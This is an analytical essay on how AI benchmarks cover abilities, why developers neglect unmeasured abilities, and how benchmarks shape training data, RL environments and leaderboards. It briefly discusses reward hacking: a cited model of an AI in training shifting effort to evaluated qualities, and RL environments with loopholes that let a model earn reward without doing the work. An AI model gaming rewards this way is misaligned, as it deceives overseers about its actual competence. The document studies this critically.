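Bench-2-CoP treats an ability as either present in a question or absent, but a question can need a little logic or a great deal. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates each task on 18 demands. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), scores each demand from 0, for tasks that don't need the ability, to "5+". Each level has a description and three example tasks.

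Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. In the Sally–Anne test from psychology, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

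GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those that five people had settled on. Zhou and colleagues then give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of one demand. They use only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands don't distort the curve. They define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in knowledge of natural science is 4.3. This definition of ability is close to the definition of a capability given by Voudouris and colleagues.

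The ratings help explain why one model can do well on one test of mathematical reasoning and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K but 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH. Its abilities in numerical, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about level 4, and sometimes 5.

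Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether a given language model would answer a question correctly. They measured its success by the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over 15 language models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones.

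In a summary on Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team advertises "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. The number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions and applies to familiar tasks. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

Predictions this good could greatly reduce the testing needed for broad coverage. An evaluator would need tests for each kind and level of demand, and could then estimate a model's performance on tasks that nobody had tested. But the tasks in this experiment were new only to the predictor, and because they came from published benchmarks, the language models may well have been trained on similar ones. The contingent account implies that the predictions should be worse for tasks that developers have never trained for, and the experiment didn't include a set of such tasks.

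Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their designers say they test. They count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it includes both easier and harder questions. A benchmark should also have an average demand below 2 for every ability it isn't supposed to test.

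None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Six didn't measure any ability by this standard. The designers of the other 14 claimed to test 40 abilities between them, as classified by the ADeLe list, but only eight of those met the standard. MedCalcBench was designed to test medical calculation, but the only ability it measured by this standard was attention. Its questions require the model to find the relevant facts in patient information.

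The ADeLe Team uses these results to calculate a percentage for each benchmark, dividing the number of abilities both claimed and measured by the number either claimed or measured. The science benchmark SciBench scores highest, at 40 per cent, and nine of the 14 benchmarks score zero.

These figures sound worse than they are, because the standard is strict. If every question in a logic test had a demand of exactly 4 for logical reasoning, the standard deviation would be 0 and the test would fail the standard. It would still require a lot of logic, but it couldn't show at what level a model's performance begins to drop. Benchmarks seldom test an ability over a wide range of difficulty without also testing others. That is a more careful claim than the one in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which summarises the finding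 as "Current AI benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure".

The demands that hardly appear are more informative about coverage. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that most of the 20 benchmarks they studied were at level 0 for understanding other minds and for spatial reasoning. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions could be used to measure understanding of other minds, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of good benchmarks for it at recent AI conferences. They chose the 20 benchmarks to represent the field, so this is decent evidence of a real gap, at least among tests from 2024.

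ADeLe also leaves out some abilities. It covers only text tasks, so it has no ratings for hearing or for controlling a robot, and it has few questions at the highest levels. Zhou and colleagues adapted its list of abilities from research on people, animals and machines, and they concede in a supplement that all such lists are "culture-laden". They left out working memory because they thought the concept was not very informative about AI systems. That was reasonable for models that answered one question at a time, but it is harder to defend for models that work for hours and depend on their own notes, as in ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench.

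### Finding concepts inside a model

People wrote the lists for Bench-2-CoP and ADeLe and may have left things out. Competency Gaps, a method from Bohacek and colleagues, takes its list from inside a language model. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that breaks the model's internal activity into concepts.

As a language model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, $h$. One number rarely stands for one concept, because the model usually represents many more concepts than it has numbers and has to spread each concept over many of them. The autoencoder learns to rewrite $h$ as a sum

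$$h \approx \sum_{c} a_c d_c$$

where $d_c$ is a fixed pattern for concept $c$ and $a_c$ is how strongly that concept is active. Its training rewards it for reproducing $h$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $a_c$ at zero. (This is what "sparse" refers to.) The result is a dictionary of thousands or even millions of patterns. Another language model then looks at the texts that activate each pattern and writes a label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

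To measure coverage, Bohacek and colleagues run every question in a benchmark through the model. For each question $i$, they compute $s_{c,i}$, the average activation of concept $c$ per token, so that long questions don't count for more than short ones. The coverage of concept $c$ in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts in the dictionary. The top line is the concept's total activation over the benchmark, and the bottom line is the average total for all concepts. If a dictionary had three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0, their coverage would be 2, 1 and 0. The score for a whole set of benchmarks is the average over the benchmarks in it.

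This measure gives each concept its own score, and a concept counts as missing only if that score is almost zero. The measure therefore differs from the share of a list.

The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Most concepts had low coverage scores, while a few had very high ones. One of the ten best-covered concepts was "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams".

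Together, the ten benchmarks left out 314 concepts, about 1 per cent of the total. Many concerned the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining why it needs more information or what its limitations are. Others were legal, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". The concepts with the lowest scores above zero included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay.

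By the simple definition of coverage, the ten benchmarks cover about 99 per cent of this list. This does not mean that they test nearly everything a model can do, because a concept becomes active when a text mentions or suggests it, whether or not the question tests any related ability. The football result presumably means that some benchmarks contain a lot of sports news.

This also casts some doubt on the missing concepts. The formula uses the text of the questions, but an assistant would normally ask for more information in its answer. A mathematics problem with a missing number would test that ability well without mentioning it. Some of the 314 concepts may therefore be counted as missing even though the benchmarks test them. The finding is still plausible, because these ten benchmarks consist largely of questions with a fixed right answer, which leave little room for an assistant to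 ask for clarification or explain its limits.

Competency Gaps is more convincing on subject matter, where a question's text is a good guide to what the question tests. It identified compilers and computer security as poorly covered in SWE-bench, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. Benchmark designers can use results like these to identify specific topics to add.

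The same activations can reveal weaknesses that an overall average hides. For each concept, Bohacek and colleagues average the model's scores on the questions, giving more weight to those in which the concept is more active. Llama scored lowest on concepts related to polite refusal, professional boundaries and time, among others. They note that a low score may only mean that a concept tends to occur in hard questions.

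The scores changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a fifth of the questions. An autoencoder from another company's model produced similar themes but not the same individual concepts. Neither check addresses the method's main limitation, that an autoencoder can only find concepts the model represents. If developers had neglected an ability so thoroughly that the model lacked the concepts for it, Competency Gaps would report no gap. Factor analysis also misses abilities that every model lacks.

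ADeLe and Competency Gaps use different lists and mostly different benchmarks, but both find that ability tests contain little about understanding other people and dealing with them. The two results have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for the finding. Bohacek and colleagues suspect that such gaps in tests also lead to gaps in models, which is a separate question.

### Why a missing score does not show a missing ability

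All three methods examine the tests. To learn about a particular model, a reader has to check which scores exist for it, and a missing score is easy to misread. The study of Indian models looked for published results in eight areas and found none for those models in cybersecurity, image understanding, video understanding or scientific research.

The developers may never have run those tests, or may have run them without publishing the results. The test may also not apply. India's Varya, for instance, generates videos, so a benchmark of questions about videos doesn't measure how well it works. Of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports through this programme, ten had published no results in any of the eight areas, and some had not yet released a model.

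Leading developers also leave some benchmark scores unreported. Claude Opus 5 had the study's highest score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2 per cent, but the study found no scores from Anthropic on three other programming benchmarks. A reader who saw only those three might think Claude was weak at programming.

A missing score is different from a low one. BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web, was one of three benchmarks in the study with published scores for leading models, mid-sized models and Indian models. Kimi K3 scored 91.2 per cent and the best Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scored 49.5 per cent. The gap is evidence of a real difference in ability, as far as one benchmark can provide it.

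To keep the two apart, the study rates the evidence in each area separately from the models. Its Benchmark Maturity Index gives up to two points each for a widely shared benchmark, the number of leading models with scores, independent checks, and the number of Indian results. General knowledge and reasoning gets seven points out of eight, while cybersecurity gets two. The index is a first attempt that nobody has validated, and its last component lowers an area's rating just because Indian developers haven't published results there. But readers can use it to see that a missing score in cybersecurity means less than one in an area where almost everyone reports.

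A missing score can be weak evidence of a poor result. If a company publishes dozens of scores with every release and suddenly omits one that all its competitors report, it is reasonable to guess that the score was disappointing. There is no such reason for suspicion if a company never publishes scores. Evaluators who have access to the model can check by running the test themselves.

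## Why developers have reason to neglect abilities nobody measures

The argument about contingent capabilities also needs a reason to expect developers to often neglect the abilities that benchmarks miss. Economists have explained why employees neglect work that isn't measured, and their explanation applies fairly well to companies.

*Neglect* means that an ability falls short because the developer put little effort into it, not because it was out of reach. Almost any ability would improve if a developer dropped everything else, so a sensible baseline is the level the ability would have reached if the developer had divided the same total effort according to what its users value.

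### Rewarding some tasks and not others

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the exam.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much effort $e_i$ to put into each of several tasks. The effort costs the worker $C(e)$ and brings the employer a benefit $B(e)$. The employer sees only a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the last unit of effort costs as much as it earns.

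In the main version of the model, the cost depends only on the worker's total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other task more costly. A higher rate for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best rate for task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

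Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other ($C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure the same effect within each task). The worker's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. If the tasks compete for effort, $C_{12}$ is positive and the employer should pay less for task 1 than its value alone would justify. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay more. This case is the model's nearest equivalent to transfer.

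A homeowner can check whether a builder finished on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if these qualities are essential, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

The model simplifies by assuming that the worker chooses once, pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, and the noise follows a normal distribution. It also assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers. The most important assumption here is that tasks compete for effort. This fits AI developers quite well, because they can move engineers, money and computing power from one ability to another.

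A homeowner can withdraw a harmful bonus and pay the builder a fixed price, but nobody can stop customers and investors from rewarding AI developers for high benchmark scores.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the model to AI by putting a benchmark designer in the employer's place. The designer publishes a weighted total of the scores on many test questions, and a developer divides its effort between activities such as pre-training and reinforcement learning. The expected score on question $j$ is then

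$$\mathbb{E}[y_j] = \sum_k M_{jk}\,v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the weight of question $k$ and $M_{jk}$ is large when the same activities improve both $j$ and $k$. If question $j$ has no weight, its own term disappears. Whatever improvement remains comes from work that the developer did for the sake of other questions, so an unmeasured ability depends entirely on transfer.

Developers can also neglect measured abilities that are expensive to improve. Haupt and colleagues estimated costs for a family of models with 4 billion parameters. For some questions, the cheapest way to raise the score was more pre-training, and for others it was training on worked examples. The median cost was 29 times higher for the questions in the first group. A plain average gives every question the same weight, so a developer that wants to raise it would start with the questions that are cheapest to improve.

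### A developer with ten units of effort

A small example shows how much transfer an unmeasured ability needs. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between a measured ability $m$ and an unmeasured ability $u$:

$$m = e_m, \qquad u = e_u + t\,e_m, \qquad e_m + e_u = 10$$

The number $t$ is the transfer ratio from $m$ to $u$. The developer's payoff is $3\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$. The square roots give both abilities diminishing returns, and the 3 reflects the extra sales and attention that come with a published score.

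With no transfer, the developer does best when the last unit of effort earns the same on either ability. This happens when $m$ is nine times $u$, so the developer chooses $m = 9$ and $u = 1$. It would choose 5 and 5 if the payoff weighted the two abilities equally, and 8 and 2 if the payoff weighted $m$ twice as heavily as $u$. The reward for $u$ is the same in all three cases, so the developer takes effort away from $u$ only because $m$ has become more rewarding.

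The last column of this table shows what $u$ would be if the developer gave the two abilities equal weight, which is taken here to be what users want:

| Transfer $t$ | Effort on $m$ | Effort on $u$ | $m$ | $u$ | $u$ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Weak transfer can remove direct work on an ability without making up for the lost effort. At $t = 0.1$, the developer stops working on $u$ because every unit of work on $m$ also improves $u$ a little, but $u$ ends up no better than it was without transfer. At $t = 0.05$, $u$ is slightly worse, at about 0.95, because the developer withdraws direct effort faster than transfer replaces it.

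At $t = 0.5$ the developer still does no direct work on $u$, but this is no longer neglect. A developer that gave both abilities equal weight would also work only on $m$, because that now improves both so well. In this example, the missing test stops mattering once $t$ reaches about 0.38. That figure depends on the square roots and the weights, but it is well below 1. Yang and colleagues measured transfer ratios between mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and found some above 0.38 and some below.

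Wang and Huang (2026) prove a more general result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They model how an AI system in training divides its effort, but the mathematics applies equally to a company. An evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter. A covered quality influences behaviour with weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ and an uncovered one with weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the quality's true value, $r_i$ is its reward in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. Relative to its true value, an uncovered quality always has the lowest weight, so it never gets more effort than it should and usually gets less.

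Wang and Huang's proof assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which rules out transfer. They add that the problem would be smaller if the qualities were related, but that some shortfall would remain unless they were perfectly related. This second claim is too strong, because in the example a transfer ratio of 0.5 is enough to eliminate the shortfall.

### When an incomplete goal does damage

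In the example, an unmeasured ability improves less than it should. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that pursuing an incomplete goal can also leave people worse off than they were at the start.

They imagine a world with several attributes that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine improves the world according to a *proxy*, a stand-in goal that counts some of the attributes and omits others. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because if any more of it remained, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts.

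This may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very bad. But the total value to people eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the possible states with at least a given value always form a closed and bounded set). This holds, for instance, when each attribute matters less as people get more of it and increasing any attribute uses up resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for this to happen.

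Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a system that recommends content online. Its total value to people is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, a total of 18. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through a state where all four are at 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, by which point the total has dropped to 14.1. Someone who checked only at the beginning would conclude that the proxy was working.

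AI developers don't fully meet the conditions. An AI model can't get worse at translation without limit, because the worst it can do is fail every time. Transfer between abilities also breaks the assumption that giving up an unmeasured ability always frees resources for a measured one. If practice in mathematics improves logic as a side effect, a developer gains nothing by making logic worse. Developers' resources also grow, while those in the theoretical model are fixed.

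Still, abilities a model already has can decline. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model's skill in science declined with further training on mathematics.

### What teachers did in Chicago

Schools provide evidence on how people respond when only some of their work counts. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) studies a policy that Chicago's public schools introduced in 1996–97. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before they could move up a grade. The district also put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils met national norms in reading, and could then reassign or dismiss its staff.

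The policy applied to the whole district at once, so Jacob had no exempt Chicago schools for comparison. Jacob used pupils' records from before the policy to predict later scores, allowing for family background, earlier results and existing trends. Jacob also compared Chicago with other cities in Illinois and the Midwest that had no such policy and whose scores had moved with Chicago's until 1996.

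Chicago's scores on the Iowa test then rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, relative to the other cities. By comparison, cutting class sizes from 22 pupils to 15 in a Tennessee experiment raised scores by about 0.20.

The gains did not carry over to the state's own exam, which had no consequences under the policy. Chicago's scores on that exam kept rising, but no faster than before. Jacob estimates a slightly negative effect after allowing for earlier trends. The two exams had a similar multiple-choice format, although the state exam reportedly put more weight on problem-solving.

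Results on individual questions from the Iowa test help explain the difference. Between the mid-1990s and 1998, the share of correct answers on one version of the mathematics exam rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points for more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. In reading, pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the exam and by 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils were trying harder and giving up less often. Teachers also cheated more, but this could explain only a very small part of the gains.

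Scores also rose in science and social studies, which didn't count towards promotion or probation, but the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Jacob concludes that schools moved effort away from the subjects that didn't count. They may have, but scores in those subjects would also have grown more slowly if teachers had worked harder on reading and mathematics and taught the other subjects as before. Either response would be neglect under the definition above if parents wanted a more even balance.

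Other studies have found better results for subjects that didn't count. Winters, Trivitt and Greene (2010), in *The impact of high stakes testing on student proficiency*, compared Florida schools just above and just below the threshold for threatened sanctions. Pupils in the threatened schools made substantial gains in mathematics and reading, and also in science, which carried no penalty. An earlier report by Winters (2008) found some evidence that the progress in mathematics and reading had made the progress in science possible.

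*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in rural India in which bonuses for teachers raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language over two years. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in subjects without a bonus. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the evidence from Chicago.

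The findings from the three places are consistent with the multitask model, which allows rewards to increase total effort and work on one task to help with another. Reading is useful in almost every school subject, so its transfer ratio may be high. The findings do contradict the simpler claim that every unmeasured task suffers. In Chicago, the clearest failure of gains to carry over was between two exams in the same subjects. Similarly, newer language models lost their apparent lead when a test used an unfamiliar format.

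### Customers, private tests, reputation and growing budgets

Companies differ from teachers in ways that could protect unmeasured abilities, most obviously in having customers who use the product and may notice what it can't do. The worked example already includes this effect, since the developer gains something from $u$ even without a test. With no transfer, doubling the weight on $u$ raises $u$ from 1 to about 3.1, and tripling it raises $u$ to 5, which removes the neglect entirely. Customers' complaints can therefore reduce or remove neglect, provided they affect what the developer earns.

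Customer pressure works best for abilities that customers use often and can judge for themselves, such as writing programs that run. It works much less well when they can't check the result. Someone who needs a translation into Somali, for example, usually can't read it. Customers also have little influence if they are few, if the harm falls on somebody else, or if every developer neglects the same ability, which leaves no better model to switch to.

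Developers can also run private tests, which may reveal that a model is bad at something they would like to improve. But the tests don't help if the developer has little to gain from the improvement. In the worked example, the developer knows exactly how low $u$ is and still doesn't raise it.

However, managers can use a private test to reward their own research teams for work that no public benchmark scores.

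In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person watches all the attributes and regularly changes the proxy to include those where a little more effort would currently do the most good. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. A developer would do the equivalent by testing widely and using the results to choose what to train next. If it tests widely but keeps the same targets, the neglect continues, and outsiders learn of it no sooner than before.

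A developer's reputation gives it a reason to look beyond the next release. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that people take better care of a hard-to-measure asset, such as customers' goodwill, when they own it. They use this to explain why fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant's long-term value decline, but a franchisee would bear that loss.

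AI developers are more like franchisees because they own their reputations. This should lead them to fix neglected abilities when customers eventually notice the failures and blame the developer. The fix may come slowly, because a benchmark score brings attention on the day of release, while a lost reputation costs money later. Reputation can also delay the discovery of neglect, because buyers who know that a model is excellent at mathematics and programming may assume it is good at everything else and not check.

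Growing budgets can improve every ability at once. If the developer in the example had 50 units of effort instead of 10, then without any transfer it would choose $m = 45$ and $u = 5$. Users who need $u$ to be at least 4 would have what they need, but a developer that gave both abilities equal weight would have reached $u = 25$, five times as much. Growth can therefore hide neglect, because users see the ability improve with each new model and have no reason to suspect that it could be much better.

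More money would help $u$ further if extra work on $m$ stopped bringing a return. Suppose the benchmark for $m$ saturates at 9, so that a better model can't get a higher score and buyers don't notice the difference. A developer with 20 units would then spend 9 on $m$ and the other 11 on $u$. This split would last only until someone published a harder test of $m$.

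## How benchmarks influence what models are trained on

A benchmark can affect a model when its developer filters pre-training text, builds or buys RL environments, chooses between several trained versions, and decides which scores to publish at release. Developers keep most of this work confidential, so the evidence is uneven. There is a good experiment on pre-training text, but the evidence on RL environments is mostly testimony and reported prices. A public leaderboard has produced enough data for outsiders to study how developers choose between versions.

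### Filtering text for pre-training

Developers can collect more web text than they want to use, so they filter it for quality. Quality depends on the task, because a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article are useful for different things. Researchers often choose a filter by training a model on the text it keeps, checking the model's benchmark scores and adjusting the filter. To build DCLM, an open dataset, researchers compared several sets of example documents in this way and chose a filter that favours web pages resembling simple explanations from Reddit and a collection of instructions for chatbots.

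*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tests what happens when researchers aim at benchmarks openly. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, starts with 10 million sampled documents and thousands of benchmark questions. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers then rank all the documents by their similarity to each question and give document $j$ the score

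$$S_j = \max_i v(r_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the document's rank for question $i$, and $v$ is a function that gives better ranks a higher value. A document therefore scores well if it is very close to any one question, even if it is far from all the others. Finally, a simple classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of the sample, and the researchers use it to filter billions of other documents.

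Researchers trained more than 500 models to compare ways of filtering training data. When they filtered the data to target ten common benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, their models scored as well on them as models trained with the best existing filters, using 35 to 55 per cent of the computing power. They targeted the benchmarks' training questions, and targeting the test questions instead made almost no difference, so leaked answers don't explain the saving.

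Choosing training text to match a single benchmark produced much narrower models. One model was trained on text chosen to resemble WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 72.2 per cent on WinoGrande but only 27.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent. A model of the same size trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0 per cent on MMLU.

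The researchers also aimed at 39 other benchmarks and tested each kind of model on both sets. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters:

| Text chosen to resemble | Ten common benchmarks (%) | 39 other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ten common benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's examples | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model aimed at the ten common benchmarks did best of the three on those and worst on the rest. The argument about neglect predicts this, although the shortfall of about two points is modest. DCLM's filter is also not a neutral comparison, because the 39 benchmarks come from DCLM's own test collection and its team had probably tuned the filter on some of them.

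The effect may be weaker in the largest models. Small models did best with only the closest 3 per cent of the text, while larger ones did better with more variety. The researchers estimate the best percentage to keep as $4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100 per cent (no filtering) at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but that is hundreds of times more than the largest run in the study, and the researchers warn that a different curve may fit better as the percentage approaches 100. They also found that the best percentage rises more slowly for models trained on much more text than their size requires, as commercial models usually are. The experiment covered only English text, without code, and the researchers didn't check whether the differences survive post-training.

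It is well established that choosing training text with a benchmark in mind changes what a model is good at, and that open research projects use benchmarks to tune their filters. It is reasonable to infer that the leading companies do the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support this inference with their finding that newer models lost their lead once every model had been trained for the test.

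### Building environments near benchmarks

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks reinforcement learning (RL) gives developers more room to aim at benchmarks than pre-training does. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that pre-training requires little choice about data because developers want all they can get, whereas for RL somebody has to decide which environments to make. He said developers want good results on release day, so they ask what training would help and "take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations). He thought this happened inadvertently.

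Sutskever tried to explain why models do so well on hard tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Benchmark-inspired training can explain this only if what models learn also transfers poorly, as Sutskever acknowledged, since otherwise practice for the tests would improve everyday work too. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. Another possible explanation he offered is that RL itself makes models too narrowly focused.

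A month later, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that "training on the test set is a new art form". A benchmark almost always has answers that a program can check, so developers can easily build similar tasks with the same kind of grader and use them for RL. Karpathy thinks teams at AI companies "inevitably" do this, which makes their models good at the tests and at tasks close to them.

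Both accounts come from people who know the field well, but neither describes a specific decision at a specific company. Sutskever prefaced part of his account with "from what I hear". His company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new research ideas instead of larger versions of current methods, so he has some interest in pointing out the weaknesses of those methods. Karpathy invests in Prime Intellect, which runs an exchange for RL environments, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). His criticism seems unlikely to help that investment.

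Some more direct evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI. They report that Prime Intellect offers payments for environments based on well-known benchmarks. Coding environments have also used the format of SWE-bench. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench team automatically produced tasks for a similar benchmark, starting with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. The team kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, all such tests passed after it, and nothing that had worked before stopped working. This left 21,336 tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect AI companies to use much the same procedure, and report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which was also the source for SWE-rebench.

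This shows that tests and training tasks can be nearly identical in form, but not that developers copied the form to raise a score. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, alleges that some data companies in China create benchmarks and then sell developers training packs from the same source as the questions, or reworded versions of the questions. If true, this would be deliberate steering, but the article is trade journalism and relies partly on unnamed insiders.

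The same article reports that buyers now check each supplier by training with and without its data and comparing the results. If they use public benchmarks for this comparison, data that improves only abilities those benchmarks don't measure will appear useless.

### What developers spend on environments, and in which fields

Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on environments for coding and computer use much lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year. The investment firm expected spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would mean $150 million to $250 million from a base of $50 million. Wing has a stake in the sector because it helped fund Bespoke Labs, which raised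 $40 million to build environments that both train and test models (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

The more recent figures cover training data in general and don't separate RL environments from other work. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from developers of general-purpose models, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

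Prices are better evidence of neglect than these totals. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives a comparable figure for China, about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a complex piece of office work. The environment company Mechanize estimates that training on a task uses about another $2,400 of computing power. A thousand tasks for a neglected ability would therefore cost roughly $2.6 million to $4.4 million, excluding the software around them. By comparison, OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2026 was projected to be about $19 billion.

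Cost, then, is rarely a good reason for a large developer to leave out any one ability. The people who make environments say the scarce resource is management. Someone has to supervise the experts, check that they aren't using a language model to write the tasks, and find the loopholes that let a model earn the reward without doing the work. This effort is limited and has to be divided among abilities, much like the effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

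The first environments covered mathematics and coding, because programs can easily check the results. Coding was still the most in demand by early 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, who believe buyers were acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Other environments covered accounting, medical records and chip design, and spending had begun to rise in photography, music and design. Demand for mathematics may have been shrinking. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which agrees with the low transfer ratios Yang and colleagues found from mathematics to logic and puzzles.

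### Choosing the version that voters prefer

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

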